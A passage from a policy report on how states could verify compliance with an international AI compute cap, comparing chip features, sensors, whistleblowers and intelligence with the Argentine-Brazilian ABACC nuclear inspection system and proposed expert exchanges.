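The undeclared hall beside the gas-fired power station would have none of this equipment. Harack and colleagues accept that states would still need satellites and intelligence operations to check whether the list of declared sites was complete.

### Six layers of verification

Governments can combine technical checks with information from people, so that the system still works if one part fails. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six possible layers of verification, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews.

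| Layer | What it could prove | Protection for secrets | Who must trust what | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code and models the chips ran | Good, if the logs stay encrypted | Both sides must trust the chip's designer and factory | Some features exist but have serious security problems |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Good, if only vetted machines read the traffic | Both sides must trust the taps | Needs development, and perhaps redesigned hardware |
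| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether the declared jobs account for all the computing | Depends on a secure cluster that re-runs some jobs | Both sides must trust the sensors and the cluster | Needs development |
| Whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about, at any site | Private reports on narrow subjects limit leaks | Investigators must trust the informant | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Staff may reveal unrelated secrets | No equipment, unless inspectors use lie detectors | Could start soon |
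| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | None for the country under surveillance | Other countries must trust the agency | Already operating |

Baker and colleagues think that each of the six layers could verify compliance by itself if governments developed it fully, and that the layers are largely independent. If they are fully independent and each has an even chance of missing a violation, all six will miss it one time in 64. But an undeclared site may have no taps, sensors or trustworthy chips, which would leave only the three layers that rely on people. With the same odds, all three would miss the violation one time in eight. The chance is probably higher, because a small, loyal staff makes all three less effective.

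The technical layers could cover hidden sites only if nearly every AI chip in the world carried the right features or devices. That might become realistic for new chips, but it would be much harder for the millions already in use. For now, detecting hidden sites would depend mostly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues also think people could evade all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

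Their system looks for thousands of chips working for several months. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, 2,000 H100s would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in 60 days, four times MIRI's proposed cap. A system that caught only work on this scale would miss smaller violations of the cap, but it might suit an agreement with a higher limit.

An international body could operate the sensors, interview staff and receive reports from whistleblowers, while national agencies continued to spy. Other countries would then have some evidence that did not come from an American or Chinese agency.

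### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil have used a mixed system for inspecting nuclear material since the early 1990s. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. The inspectors normally work in their own country's nuclear industry and serve the agency only when it calls them.

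According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), each country appoints two of the four members of the governing Commission and six of the twelve members of the Secretariat, which plans inspections and evaluates the results. The two most senior officials exchange jobs every year. Neither country can outvote the other, and both receive the same conclusion from the Secretariat instead of relying only on their own assessments.

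In 2024, the inspectors carried out 112 inspections and 61 visits to check facility designs, and the Secretariat found no violations. Seventeen of the inspections were unannounced. The work took 543 inspector-days, or about ten days for each of the 55 inspectors. In 2025, the number of inspections rose to 119, according to ABACC's website.

Part-time inspection would help with the problem of pay, because an AI engineer could keep a job in industry and inspect for two weeks a year. Inspecting the world's 335 to 1,325 large data centres as often and for as long as ABACC inspects its 75 facilities would take roughly 250 to 970 such inspectors. But they would take what they learned home with them, as UNSCOM's borrowed experts did. To prevent this, governments would probably have to choose university researchers or retired engineers, or let inspectors see only the chips and the results of automated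 tests.

ABACC's system also addresses the suspicion that two countries might protect each other. Under an agreement that took effect in 1994, the IAEA inspects alongside ABACC, and the two agencies share some cameras and accounting software. If the United States and China inspected each other's data centres, other governments might similarly worry that both had decided to ignore the cap. A few outside inspectors at each visit could reassure them while the two powers still did most of the inspecting.

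Argentina and Brazil signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980 and spent the following decade exchanging information and building trust before they created ABACC, as the agency's *Messages from the Secretaries* recounts. That makes ABACC a less encouraging example for the United States and China, which have barely begun that process. The computing they would inspect also matters more to their military power than nuclear facilities did to Argentina's and Brazil's. Like the IAEA, ABACC has no spies or satellites, so a search for a secret plant would depend heavily on intelligence from elsewhere.

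### Countries without frontier laboratories

Countries that don't develop the most advanced AI could supply inspectors who have less reason to steal secrets or protect their own companies. A September 2026 Lowy Institute commentary proposes that Australia prepare for this role. Australia has no frontier models, but it has both verification and political experience. In 1996, when a single country could block the nuclear test-ban treaty by withholding its consent, Australia saved the text by taking it directly to the UN General Assembly.

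Australia could also test verification methods in its own data centres. It hosts 160 and has 90 more in development, and the government could invite some operators to install monitoring equipment and let researchers try to defeat it. The country's safeguards office checks compliance with nuclear and chemical obligations, while its new AI Safety Institute advises on AI. Neither has a mandate to verify an AI agreement, and the commentary recommends a research programme that would connect them.

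The commentary acknowledges that Australia, as an ally of the United States, would not be neutral. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and its government has an agreement with Anthropic to evaluate models jointly. China would have good reason to worry that an Australian inspector's notes might reach the United States. Inspectors from several countries would be more credible, especially if the United States and China each chose some of them. The countries that supply inspectors could also host the neutral data centres that Harack and colleagues propose.

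Middle powers would be most useful at declared sites. Few of them could find a hidden Chinese or American data centre on their own, and Australia, for example, would probably learn about one from the United States. They could still check such a tip against commercial satellite images and trade records before repeating it, so that they would not just be passing on an American accusation.

### Exchanges of experts

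Experts can start working together before governments agree on who should inspect. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) propose an "expert verification exchange" and urge specialists in AI and nuclear weapons to talk to each other more. Panda and McKeon argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. They therefore want technical work to begin even when an agreement seems unlikely, so that negotiators can use it if the politics change.

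They also point out that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons often confuse the IAEA's checks on civilian programmes with arms-control verification between rivals. An AI treaty would probably need both kinds of verification.

American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiments, which let both sides see how well the equipment worked before relying on it in a treaty. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar exercise on a small AI cluster that contained no valuable models. One team would hide a forbidden training run among ordinary jobs, the other would try to find it with power meters and network taps, and then they would switch roles.

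Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in October that the Trump administration was pushing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites. According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), China had first raised the idea earlier in the year, and the talks covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. Adding a data centre to these visits would be a modest next step.

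Visits like these would not reveal a hidden site, because the host chooses what visitors see. But experts who had tested the equipment together could later tell their governments whether an odd power reading indicated a likely violation or a known fault in the meter. An intelligence agency working alone might easily get this wrong.
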